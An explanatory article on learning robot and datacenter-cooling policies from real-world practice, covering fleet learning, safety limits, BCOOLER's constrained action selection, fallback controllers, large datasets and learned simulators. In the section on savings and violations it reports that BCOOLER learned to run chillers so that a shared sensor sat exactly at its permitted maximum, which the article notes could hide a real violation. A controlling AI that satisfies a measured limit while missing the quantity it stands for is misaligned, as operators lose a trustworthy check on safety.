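A company with many identical robots can get more practice in the same time. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours. All the robots used the same policy and contributed to its training. The tasks included restocking grocery shelves, making tea and packing shoes, and some took three to five minutes.

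The average score rose from 0.76 with imitation to 0.95. However, offline RL on demonstrations, earlier attempts and recordings of people exploring how the tasks could fail had already raised it to 0.88 before the four hours began. The scores for the four longest tasks include credit for each completed stage, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the robots completed 95% of their attempts.

The largest of these experiments used 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a method in which people reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded, but don't correct the robots during practice. The policy learns by copying successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts of them it trains on most. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains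 the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments.

In the main test, the robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. In one working day, they made 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working and the faults took up only 1.3% of the total time. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on two robots that had supplied no training data. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the final policies were also more reliable on all five tasks tested than human operators controlling the robots remotely.

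A single robot would need almost four weeks of non-stop work to collect 660 hours of practice. Smaller groups of robots practised for the same time each, so they collected less data. With 16 robots, success at packing phones reached only 86.7%, and with eight it was lower than before the practice. How the program chose its examples also mattered. When the 16-robot version copied all successful attempts equally, its success rate fell to 64.2%, well below the starting policy's.

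In the same experiments, versions of RECAP and of the method from Xu and colleagues each raised the average success rate over the five tasks from 81% to about 85 or 86%, compared with 97.3% for the new method. But the method from Xu and colleagues used only one robot and RECAP had only one round of practice, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with the same resources.

Two other projects measured how much human help a robot still needs. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) uses a pretrained model that turns random numbers into movements. It keeps the model fixed and learns which numbers to feed into it. Practice alone raised average success from 37.5% to 71.3%, and practice with human corrections raised it to 83.8%. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) automates the choice of task, the resets and the scoring. In a six-hour run, nobody had to score an attempt,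 but people restored the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average.

The table summarises the main results.

| Project | Practice on real robots | Result | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, from Luo, Xu and colleagues | 1 to 6 hours per task | 100% success, against 49.7% for imitation | Corrections, some resets |
| Amin and colleagues, folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 1,200 attempts | 97% success | Scoring, resets |
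| Xu and colleagues, driving a screw | 400 to 1,000 attempts | 20% to 65% | Scoring, corrections, choosing when to switch policies |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, eight tasks | 60 robot-hours | Score from 0.76 to 0.95 | Corrections |
| *Find Something You Can't Do*, eight tasks | 6 hours in a representative run | 55% to 71.9% | Restoring the scene 30 times |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, packing a phone | 660 robot-hours | 79.2% to 98.3% | Scoring, resets |

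### What prior training changed and what it didn't

Even before researchers had large pretrained robot models to start from, robots could learn some tasks in hours. HIL-SERL started from only a pretrained image network and a few demonstrations, and in 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already listed demonstrations as a way to reduce the data needed. The larger models mainly made longer tasks practical, such as making coffee or packing several objects in order. A robot whose policy already completes most stages of a task can spend its practice on the stages that still fail.

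The hours of practice leave out most of the data, because Amin and colleagues first pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. A real-world dataset that large was out of reach according to the 2019 argument, although engineers can collect it once and reuse it for many tasks. Lazic and colleagues had no pretrained model of datacenters, but they needed less data because they used what they knew about the building's layout.

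A small budget still rules out finding a solution by luck. If random movements complete a task once in 10,000 attempts and a robot makes 180 attempts an hour, the first success will take 56 hours on average. A policy that already has a 20% success rate succeeds once every five attempts on average.

It also makes it hard to learn a strategy very different from the starting one. Xu and colleagues found that removing the penalty for departing from the large model's proposals hurt performance more than removing any other part of their method. A robot trying to push in a plug can discover wiggling because it is a small change from pushing. If the best method required a different grip or another order of steps, a person would probably have to demonstrate it.

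Rare failures are the hardest to deal with. In the phone-packing test, a success rate of 98.3% meant two failures in 120 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. The 96 robots could make that many attempts in about two hours, but one robot working at the same rate would need 200 hours.

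## Staying within safety limits while learning

A robot that packs 98.3% of phones correctly is useful because a failed attempt wastes only a few minutes. In a server room or a clinic, one mistake can do much more harm, and a program that learns on the real system could make it on the first day. Engineers therefore need safety limits that hold while the policy is still poor.

### Limits as part of the learning problem

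One way to discourage dangerous actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as Zhan and colleagues did for warm air. Someone then has to decide how much energy a degree of overheating is worth, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to obtain such figures. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues keep the limits separate from the reward:

maximise R(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k for every limit k.

R(π) is the policy's expected total reward. C_k(π) is the expected total of a quantity the operator wants to limit, such as the number of five-minute steps per day with an aisle above 25°C, and V_k is the highest total the operator will accept. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it still uses penalties but adjusts their weights automatically, raising a weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. However,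 the program usually has to break the limits to find suitable weights.

A limit on expected cost can also allow a disaster. Suppose V_k is 0.1 steps a day. A policy that keeps the aisle cool for 99 days and overheats it for 50 minutes on the hundredth averages 0.1, so it meets the limit. As Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, limiting the average isn't good enough for avoiding collisions, where a single violation can be catastrophic. Stricter methods set a limit for every state instead.

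Where small violations are acceptable, an operator may want to know how much a limit would reduce the reward before choosing it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a variant in which the program learns a policy for each level of the limit V_k, so the operator can compare the extra reward with the extra violations.

Many methods keep a system within its safety limits only after training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) permits no safety violations by the finished policy, but it assumes that training happens in simulation or in a controlled setting where violations do no harm, and a plant in daily use with no simulator offers neither.

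*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result, that with high probability the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long the program runs. But the program must first estimate how the system behaves, and its policies may be unsafe during this phase. If the phase lasts t attempts and each attempt can break the limits by at most d, the bound is d × t. All the violations fall in this opening phase, when the operator of a real plant has least reason to trust the program.

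### Why violations are hard to predict

To avoid a violation, a program has to predict it, but the logs of a well-run plant contain hardly any examples. Suppose 100,000 log entries include ten violations, all from one hot afternoon. A model that never predicts a violation would be right on 99.99% of the entries. Even a better model would have examples of violations from only that afternoon, so its predictions would be least reliable near the limit, where errors do the most harm.

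Checking that every reading is within its limits now isn't enough. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states from which the policy will also stay safe. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, for example, each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours to protect the equipment. A program that turned one off at noon therefore had to manage with the others until two o'clock. If the afternoon was hot, the plant could already be certain to overheat while every temperature was still normal.

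### How BCOOLER chose its actions

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, developed BCOOLER without an accurate simulator. They had less than a year of logs from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant throughout.

Their early models often ignored the actions entirely, as the hotel's simulator did for some valves. Because the logs were so uniform, the usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the fault, so they wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but less at 2,800 kW. A test would change only the number of chillers in a recorded situation and compare the model's response with the known effect. The average score on many such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

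To make the networks use the actions, the researchers reduced the inputs to the 50 most relevant of 176 available measurements and allowed different inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still missed some effects, such as how the number of condenser pumps changes energy use, so the researchers trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. As in Google's test of random exploration in a datacenter, a small amount of varied data was more useful than a large amount of routine data.

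The researchers worked with Trane and the facility managers to draw up 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. An action limit might cap the chiller setpoint, and the program can guarantee that the limit holds by checking the setpoint before sending it. An observation limit applies to a sensor reading, such as the temperature of the water supply, so the program can only predict whether it will hold. The researchers accepted a small amount of violation of the observation limits.

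Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose its settings as follows.

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits, most of them close to the current settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design and data but different random starting weights.
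3. For a reading with an upper limit u, it discarded every combination with μ + σ > u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation.
4. On 95% of the steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest value of predicted energy use plus one standard deviation.
5. On the other 5%, it explored by choosing at random among the remaining combinations, favouring low values of predicted energy use *minus* one standard deviation.

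Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C and the average prediction is 6.7°C. If the standard deviation is 0.2°C, the combination stays on the list, because the average plus one standard deviation is 6.9°C, which is below the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.5°C, the sum is 7.2°C and the combination is removed. Uncertainty about energy use makes a combination more attractive to explore, but uncertainty about a limit makes it more likely to be removed. BCOOLER therefore explored only actions it predicted to be safe.

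This margin is thin. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a combination that barely passed the check would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The ten networks' predictions can also be similar but all wrong, since the networks are trained on the same data.

Fifteen minutes is also too short a look-ahead for switching chillers on or off, so hand-written rules determined how many to run, and the networks controlled the other settings.

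Stating the limits correctly took a lot of work, because the facility managers had never needed to write them down so exactly. One temperature limit was a formula containing six other values. Some limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the old controller took, and the researchers worked with Trane to relax those limits.

### Savings and violations

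Each of the two trials lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old controller running the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change of controller, so that neither controller's results reflected the other's decisions. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, which gave the savings of 9% and 13%. Engineers had improved the old controllers' settings before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

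BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment runs close to full capacity, which leaves the controller fewer choices. A plant is probably also most likely to exceed a temperature limit on those days, and a three-month trial covers only part of a year's weather.

BCOOLER stayed within its observation limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, so a violation didn't necessarily mean that people were uncomfortable or equipment was at risk. Comparing the two controllers is therefore better evidence than the violations alone, and their similar rates suggest that BCOOLER saved energy without making the plants noticeably less safe. The trials were too short to test versions of the program with parts removed, so nobody knows how much the uncertainty margin contributed.

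A limit on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor being accurate. BCOOLER's limit applied to the sensor on the shared supply pipe, but in some periods the chillers' own sensors read about 1°C higher. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers about 1°C above the limit, so that the shared sensor read exactly the permitted maximum. The researchers present this as a useful correction. But if the shared sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm while the reading stayed within its limit.

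### Safeguards outside the learned policy

Because the learned predictions can be wrong, engineers add protections that don't depend on them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms for the program that cools Google's own datacenters. Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to that program's, which is some evidence that the program also used RL.

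The simplest protection is to limit each setting to a narrow range. For example, BCOOLER could set a chiller's temperature only between about 4 and 11°C. In Google's datacenters, the program checks each action against the operators' list of limits before sending it, and the local control system checks it again against its own list. The second check protects against software faults and corrupted messages, but if both lists omit the same limit, neither check will enforce it.

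Engineers can also limit how fast a setting changes, which protects equipment from sudden jumps. BCOOLER capped how far each continuous setting could move in one step. Zhan and colleagues averaged each new command with the previous four. If their policy's fan speed command rose from 60% to 80%, the fan would go to 64% at once and reach 80% only after 20 minutes. This averaging would also delay the response to an emergency.

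If something goes wrong, an older controller can take over. It automatically replaced BCOOLER if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action, and an operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand. Operators could also take over whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. Google's system transfers control gradually so that the switch doesn't disturb the plant.

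*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) describes an even simpler fallback for datacenters, which is to run the fans and the water flow at very high settings. This is expensive, but it generally keeps the air cool enough and eventually brings a room back to a safe temperature after ordinary overheating. The paper also calculates a set of actions within which the program can explore without checking each new sequence for safety.

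A backup controller needs enough time to correct a mistake. The old controller may have enough in a server room, where air temperatures usually change over minutes, but a robot arm can hit something in a fraction of a second. This is one reason to follow Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' advice not to rely on a backup controller.

Robots therefore need limits that act immediately, such as caps on contact force and hand speed. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and its low-level controller keeps the target position within a centimetre of the actual one. The arm can then push steadily with at most about 10 newtons, whatever movement the policy chooses. A fast collision can still briefly produce a larger force, so the arm also needs a speed limit.

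### Testing an action in a digital twin first

A fixed range can't account for the weather or for how settings interact. Zhang and colleagues propose using their continuously updated digital twin to check each action first. Several policies, trained by different methods, each suggest an action for the current conditions, and the twin predicts the results. If an action would break a limit, the program replaces it with the closest safe one. It then selects the best candidate, which an engineer can approve, change or reject before it reaches the plant.

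*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes an earlier method that corrects actions without a full simulator. The method trains a simple model on logs to predict how an action will change each limited quantity one step later, then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the prediction within the limit. For example, a proposed fan speed might lead to a predicted 25.3°C when the limit is 25°C. If each extra percentage point of speed lowers the temperature by 0.1°C, the method adds three points. The paper reports no limit violations during learning in its experiments. However, the correction works only if the logs show how the fan affects temperature, and BCOOLER's early models failed to capture this kind of effect.

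In their case study, Zhang and colleagues required the air entering the servers to stay between 18 and 27°C, with a relative humidity of 30 to 60%. The policies they selected always met both limits in the twin. But they had also used the twin to train the policies and to reject any that broke the limits, so this result doesn't show that the policies would meet them with real servers. They report how accurately the twin reproduces six quantities, including water temperature and chiller power, but not the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, so the published results don't show whether it predicts those two well.

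### What caution costs

Narrow limits can rule out the most efficient settings. If a fan must run at 70% speed or more when 65% would be enough, it uses about 25% more power than necessary, because power rises with the cube of speed. Gamble and Gao say that Google restricted its program to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings. Even so, cooling was 12% more efficient than before the program took control, and the improvement rose to around 30% in nine months. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

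Caution can also slow learning, and the problem doesn't correct itself, because a program that avoids every action with uncertain consequences never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Punishing mistakes heavily can have a similar effect. In a test from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a program had to cross a simulated island without entering the water. Penalties for early failures made it so cautious that it stayed out of the water but never completed the task.

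Eisele and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the safe region grow. Their program learns a model of the system from existing data, then uses it to train a separate filter that blocks actions leading to failure or to states where the model is uncertain. The program then trains a control policy on the system with this filter in place. Data from this training makes the model reliable over a wider region, so the next filter can be less strict.

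Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart while moving to a target, and walking on two legs. During training, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods, and at most one per training run on the cart. But a similar method with no safety filter scored higher on both tasks, and the filtered policy's score stopped improving on the walker. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the safe region is hard to enlarge when a state consists of many numbers, and the walker's state has 17. The problem could be harder still for a chiller plant with 12 settings and 50 sensor readings.

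Extra caution doesn't always require much more energy, though. On their small testbed, Zhan and colleagues tried penalties for warm air that were five and ten times as large as the original. Cooling energy changed by less than 5%, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the temperature stayed within its limit in every run. Each run lasted only six hours, so the differences may be chance. The original policy may also have kept the temperature far enough below the limit that a larger penalty made little difference.

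### What a clean record proves

An operator who has seen no violations may want to relax the limits, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the operator has been watching. If violations occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is about e^(−pn). The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. At that rate pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

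For the 2,000 hours Zhan and colleagues reported, the upper bound is 0.0015 violations an hour, or about 13 a year. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. The table shows how many hours without a violation are needed to support stronger claims.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Hours without a violation | Time for one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one violation a month | 2,200 | 3 months |
| Less than one a year | 26,000 | 3 years |
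| Less than one in ten years | 260,000 | 30 years |

The failure rate often varies with conditions. Suppose a policy is dangerous only in heatwaves, and the test period included one. The operator has only one relevant trial, however many mild hours went well. At the same confidence level, one success is compatible with a policy that fails in up to 95% of heatwaves. Operators can learn more by also recording how close each reading came to its limit, because near misses are more common than violations.

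The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER every day, so no version ran for long. A day without violations is compatible with an average of one every eight hours. A long record can still provide evidence about the whole system of retraining, checks and fallbacks, if these stay the same.

More plants would shorten the wait. A hundred plants running the same policy could collect 260,000 hours in less than four months. But the plants would have to differ in weather and equipment to test the policy properly, and a fault in their shared software could affect all of them at once.

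## Pooling data from many machines and learning a simulator from it

Machines of the same kind can pool the data used to train a policy, as well as their safety records. A hundred of them produce a year's worth of one machine's data in less than four days. Massive datasets now exist for robot arms, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had ruled them out. By late 2026 companies had collections of a million hours, but most of those hours show people working with their hands, without a robot.

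### From seven arms to a million hours

A year before the 2019 paper, another team at Google had collected a large dataset on real robots. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over four months and about 800 robot-hours.

Nobody steered the robots. A simple script, which succeeded 15 to 30% of the time, chose the first grasps, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded in half its attempts. To score each grasp, the robot dropped whatever it had picked up and checked whether the camera image changed. People replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends. A policy trained only on these logs picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. After training on 28,000 more grasps made with the latest version of the policy, it succeeded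 in 96%.

Grasping suits this approach because the task resets itself when the robot drops the object back into the bin. Tasks like folding a shirt or plugging in a cable don't reset themselves, so later projects mostly relied on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and a policy learns to imitate the recordings. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that this is expensive because every hour requires both a robot and a person, the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

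Researchers first pooled existing datasets. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combines more than a million recorded movements, or trajectories, from 22 types of robot. *DROID* (2024) has fewer recordings but covers a wider range of places. Its operators recorded 350 hours in 52 buildings over 12 months.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company AgiBot built a 4,000-square-metre site with replicas of homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports 2,976 hours of data from 100 two-armed robots. Trained operators controlled the robots with VR headsets or motion capture. In the developers' own comparison, policies pretrained on this data did 30% better on average than policies pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, whose recordings vary a lot in quality and camera position.

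Equipment has also become cheaper. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes an open dataset of more than 3,500 hours from a two-armed station that costs $8,000, compared with about $20,000 for a popular earlier design. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that a centre in Beijing with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data by September 2026.

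The largest datasets are collected without robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, as much as all of AgiBot World every two days. By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours, and it explained that its pretraining data came from people wearing cheap recording devices.

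NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person recordings and published 100,000 of them in November 2026, with video, hand and head tracking, and written descriptions. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, estimates that collecting this much by teleoperation would take decades, but the time depends on the number of robots. A hundred robots that each recorded 2,000 hours a year would need five years and a hundred full-time operators to collect a million hours.

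| Collection | Size | Equipment | Who chose the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2018 | 580,000 grasps, about 800 hours | 7 robot arms | A script, then the learned policy |
| *DROID*, 2024 | 350 hours | Robot arms in 52 buildings | Remote operators |
| *AgiBot World Colosseo*, 2025 | 2,976 hours | 100 two-armed robots | Trained remote operators |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | Wearable devices | People using their own hands |
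| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million hours, 100,000 of them public | Cameras and motion trackers | People using their own hands |

Few companies publish what they pay for such data, but one seller's revenue gives an idea of the demand. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company, has people wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $250 million within a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*, a Chinese interview from November 2026.

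The largest real collections hold about a million hours, or 114 years, which is roughly a hundredth of the 13 thousand years that OpenAI's simulated hand practised. Of the collections in the table, only the grasping robots' data came from trial and error. The others recorded people who already knew what they were doing, and recoveries from mistakes make up about 1% of AgiBot World. As O'Shei points out, video of a human hand also lacks the forces and the limits of any particular robot's joints. Companies can now buy very large datasets of competent behaviour, but a robot still has to do most of its own exploring.

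### Variety and volume

Recordings of people help robots, even though no robot appears in them. Dyna Robotics pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, and trained other versions on less. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, their scores on 14 tasks after some further training with robot data were 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On a different task, turning a key in a lockbox, the model never succeeded with 100,000 hours or less but reached 90% with a million.

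Generalist's models needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task. The average success rate was 19% with no pretraining, 64% for the November 2025 model and 99% for the April 2026 model. Pretraining explains the first improvement, but the second is harder to attribute because the newer model also had more computing power, better training methods and some RL.

A larger collection usually also covers more places and objects, so these results don't show whether the variety or the number of hours made the difference. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the two. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, which a person can carry into any room. The robot's two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat.

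The researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects, in each of 32 environments, and in each of 32 environments that each had a different object. They trained policies on parts of this data and scored them from 0 to 1 with new objects or in new rooms. Policies trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 on new objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9, but new rooms were harder.

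The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law,

1 − S ≈ β/N^α,

where S is the score, N is the number of environments or objects, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of room and object. The policy trained on 32 combinations scored 0.93. If both figures are right, halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many combinations. The fit uses only six points, though, and nobody in the study tested the prediction.

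Extra demonstrations of the same scene soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations, the scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per combination. In another test, with 16 rooms and four objects in each, 6,400 demonstrations were hardly better than 800.

A policy trained in one kitchen can't learn which features of the kitchen matter. If every mug in the data is white and stands on a wooden table, the policy may come to depend on the colour or the wood. A single recording of a blue mug on a steel counter would provide evidence that neither matters, which a hundred more recordings of the same mug on the same table could not.

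To check the advice, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people finished the recording in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new rooms with new objects. Each policy could do only one fairly simple task, and the study doesn't cover how much data a robot needs to learn tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

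The same applies to machines already at work. In *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel discussion from the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), the roboticist Peng Pai says that driving 100 kilometres on a quiet road may add almost nothing to a model, while encountering a plastic bag at a market junction in the morning rush may add more, by revealing that the laser scanner and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. He also doubts the popular estimates of how many hours of data robots will need, since many are converted from the amount of text that language models use.

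### Why cooling plants are harder to pool

Anyone can record a useful demonstration for a robot arm, and thousands of nearly identical arms can then use it. Engineers can also pool data from different kinds of robots, because they can describe most of these robots' actions as hand movements. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes one model trained on recordings from real and simulated one-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots.

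Chiller plants have much less in common. One may have two chillers and another five, with different pumps, pipes and sensors, so the same setpoint has a different effect in each. Each plant's controller also rarely leaves its usual range of settings. Pooling logs from a thousand plants covers more settings, but the equipment varies along with them, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Suppose one plant always supplies water at 7°C and uses 500 kW, while another always supplies it at 9°C and uses 450 kW. The second plant may use less power because its water is warmer or because its chillers are newer. An analyst can correct for the age of the chillers if the records include it. But some differences, such as deposits inside the pipes, go unrecorded.

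Pooling becomes practical when an operator has real copies of a machine or plant, like the air handlers on Lazic and colleagues' server floor or Meta's similar datacenters. Operators could also divide deliberate experiments among the copies. One plant would need more than 1,200 years to try every combination of twelve settings at three levels each, while a hundred identical plants would need about 12 years. That is still too long for an exhaustive search, but each plant would take only a small part of the risk.

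### How a learned simulator works

With enough recordings, engineers can also train a simulator instead of building one from physics. The idea dates from 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber independently proposed that a program learn a model of its surroundings from experience, then use the model's predictions to improve its policy.

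1. Record what the cameras show, together with every action the robot takes.
2. Train a neural network f to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, ô[t+1] = f(o[t], a[t]). Training reduces the difference between the predicted images and the recorded ones.
3. Start from a real image and let the policy choose an action. The network predicts the next image, the policy receives this prediction as if it came from the camera, and the cycle repeats.
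4. Judge whether the imagined attempt succeeded. Engineers can count the successes to test a policy, or use them as rewards to train it.

With a learned simulator, nobody has to measure friction, write collision code or build a 3D model of each object. Cloth and liquids need no special treatment if the recordings contain enough of them. How well the simulator handles the modelling difficulties discussed so far depends on the data.

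A learned simulator can also use recordings that are unsuitable for imitation. A recording of a clumsy attempt still shows what happens when a gripper hits the side of a mug. *LDA-1B* (2026) trained a model on more than 30,000 hours of mixed data and found that noisy recordings and videos without recorded actions both helped it learn how objects behave.

Videos without recorded actions pose a problem for step 2, because the network needs an action as input. *DreamDojo* (2026), a simulator trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, infers a short code for what changed between one frame and the next and treats that code as the action. The developers name scarce action labels and limited coverage as the main obstacles to such simulators.

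### Long predictions and untried actions

In step 3, the network's output becomes its next input, so errors carry over. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of size ε, and each step multiplies the errors already present by a factor L. After n steps the total error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

If ε is 1 millimetre and L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the prediction runs. With the same ε, if L is 1, the total reaches 50 millimetres after 50 steps. If L is 1.1, it is 16 millimetres after ten steps and more than a metre after 50.

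The value of L depends on the physical system. A room that drifts back towards a steady temperature has an L below 1, since a prediction that starts half a degree too warm gradually returns to the right value. Systems in which objects touch often have an L above 1. If the model places a cup a millimetre too far over the edge of a table, it predicts that the cup falls to the floor, and every later image is wrong. Prediction errors can also raise ε, because the model's next input is a distorted image unlike anything in the training data.

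Engineers can limit the damage by predicting only a short way ahead. BCOOLER and the program by Lazic and colleagues both relied on short predictions from small learned simulators. Robot tasks often need longer predictions, and these have improved. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robot Brains Boosted by 44,000 Hours of Human Video Learning* reports that a person can interact with DreamDojo for more than a minute before the images degrade. Clear images can still show the wrong outcome, such as a gripper holding a mug that a real gripper would have dropped.

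Shorter predictions don't help with actions that are missing from the data. Skilled operators rarely drop a mug, so their recordings give a network little data for predicting what happens when a half-trained policy grips one badly. AGIBOT now keeps and labels recoveries from errors in its newest dataset, which should help with the mistakes operators make, but a learning robot also makes different ones.

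*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a small test of how much the choice of actions matters. A program had to work out which of several candidate rules governed a simple artificial world. It needed 14.7 observations on average with random actions, and 11.2 when it chose the actions for which the remaining rules' predictions differed most. Random actions are already far more varied than those in the logs of a well-run plant, so the gap between learning from such logs and learning from well-chosen experiments should be much larger.

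### Checking the predictions against real robots

Google DeepMind's robotics team compared a learned simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) starts from Veo 2, a model that generates video from written descriptions. The team trained the model further on a large set of robot recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would show from a sequence of robot positions. It predicts the views from all four cameras as one tiled image to keep them consistent.

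The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. Each test lasted eight seconds and began with the same image in reality and in the simulator. People judged both the real attempts and the generated videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. An engineer could therefore use them to choose the better policy, but not to forecast how often it would succeed.

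Both the policies and the simulator had trained on scenes like these. For a harder test, the team used an image generator to add something new to the first frame, then set up the same scene with real objects. The simulator predicted that extra soft toys on the table would harm the best policy's performance the least, a coloured cloth in the background would harm it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would harm it the most. The real results largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The error was six percentage points on the measure of ranking mistakes that Jain and colleagues used for PolaRiS. The correlation is weak evidence by itself because it covers only four kinds of change. The team also compared five policies under each kind of change and again found strong correlations, except with unfamiliar objects, where every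 policy did badly.

The videos also showed why policies failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, one policy reached for a familiar banana instead.

A learned simulator is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous in reality. The team generated hazardous scenes and ran the best policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

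The simulator still models contact poorly, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The team had not yet achieved consistent predictions lasting a minute or more.

Newer learned simulators such as RoboWorld may be even better at ranking finished policies, but that is easier than training new ones. Researchers have had poor results when training policies in simulators learned from narrow logs, as with MOPO on the NeoRL-2 benchmark and in the hotel project.

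### Does the real data have to come from the same machine?

A learned simulator is built from real data, so it supports the 2019 argument that a program without a simulator must learn from real data. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues themselves recommended learning models from a system's own data to reduce the number of trials needed.

They do weaken the next step in the 2019 argument, that all acting and exploring must happen on the real system. In a scene simulated by Veo, DeepMind's robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, and the engineers learned about the fault without breaking anything. The robot recordings probably contained few examples like this. Veo had probably learned how such objects look and move from its original training videos, which had nothing to do with robots. The 2019 argument assumes that the data has to come from the system the program will control, but for a robot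 arm, much of it can come from other robots, people and ordinary video.

Millions of videos show hands picking things up, but no similar collection of data shows how a particular chiller plant's energy use changes when its condenser water is two degrees warmer. A simulator learned from that plant's logs covers only the ways its controller used to run it. Engineers can extend the simulator only by adding physical equations, borrowing data from very similar plants or trying new settings on the plant itself.

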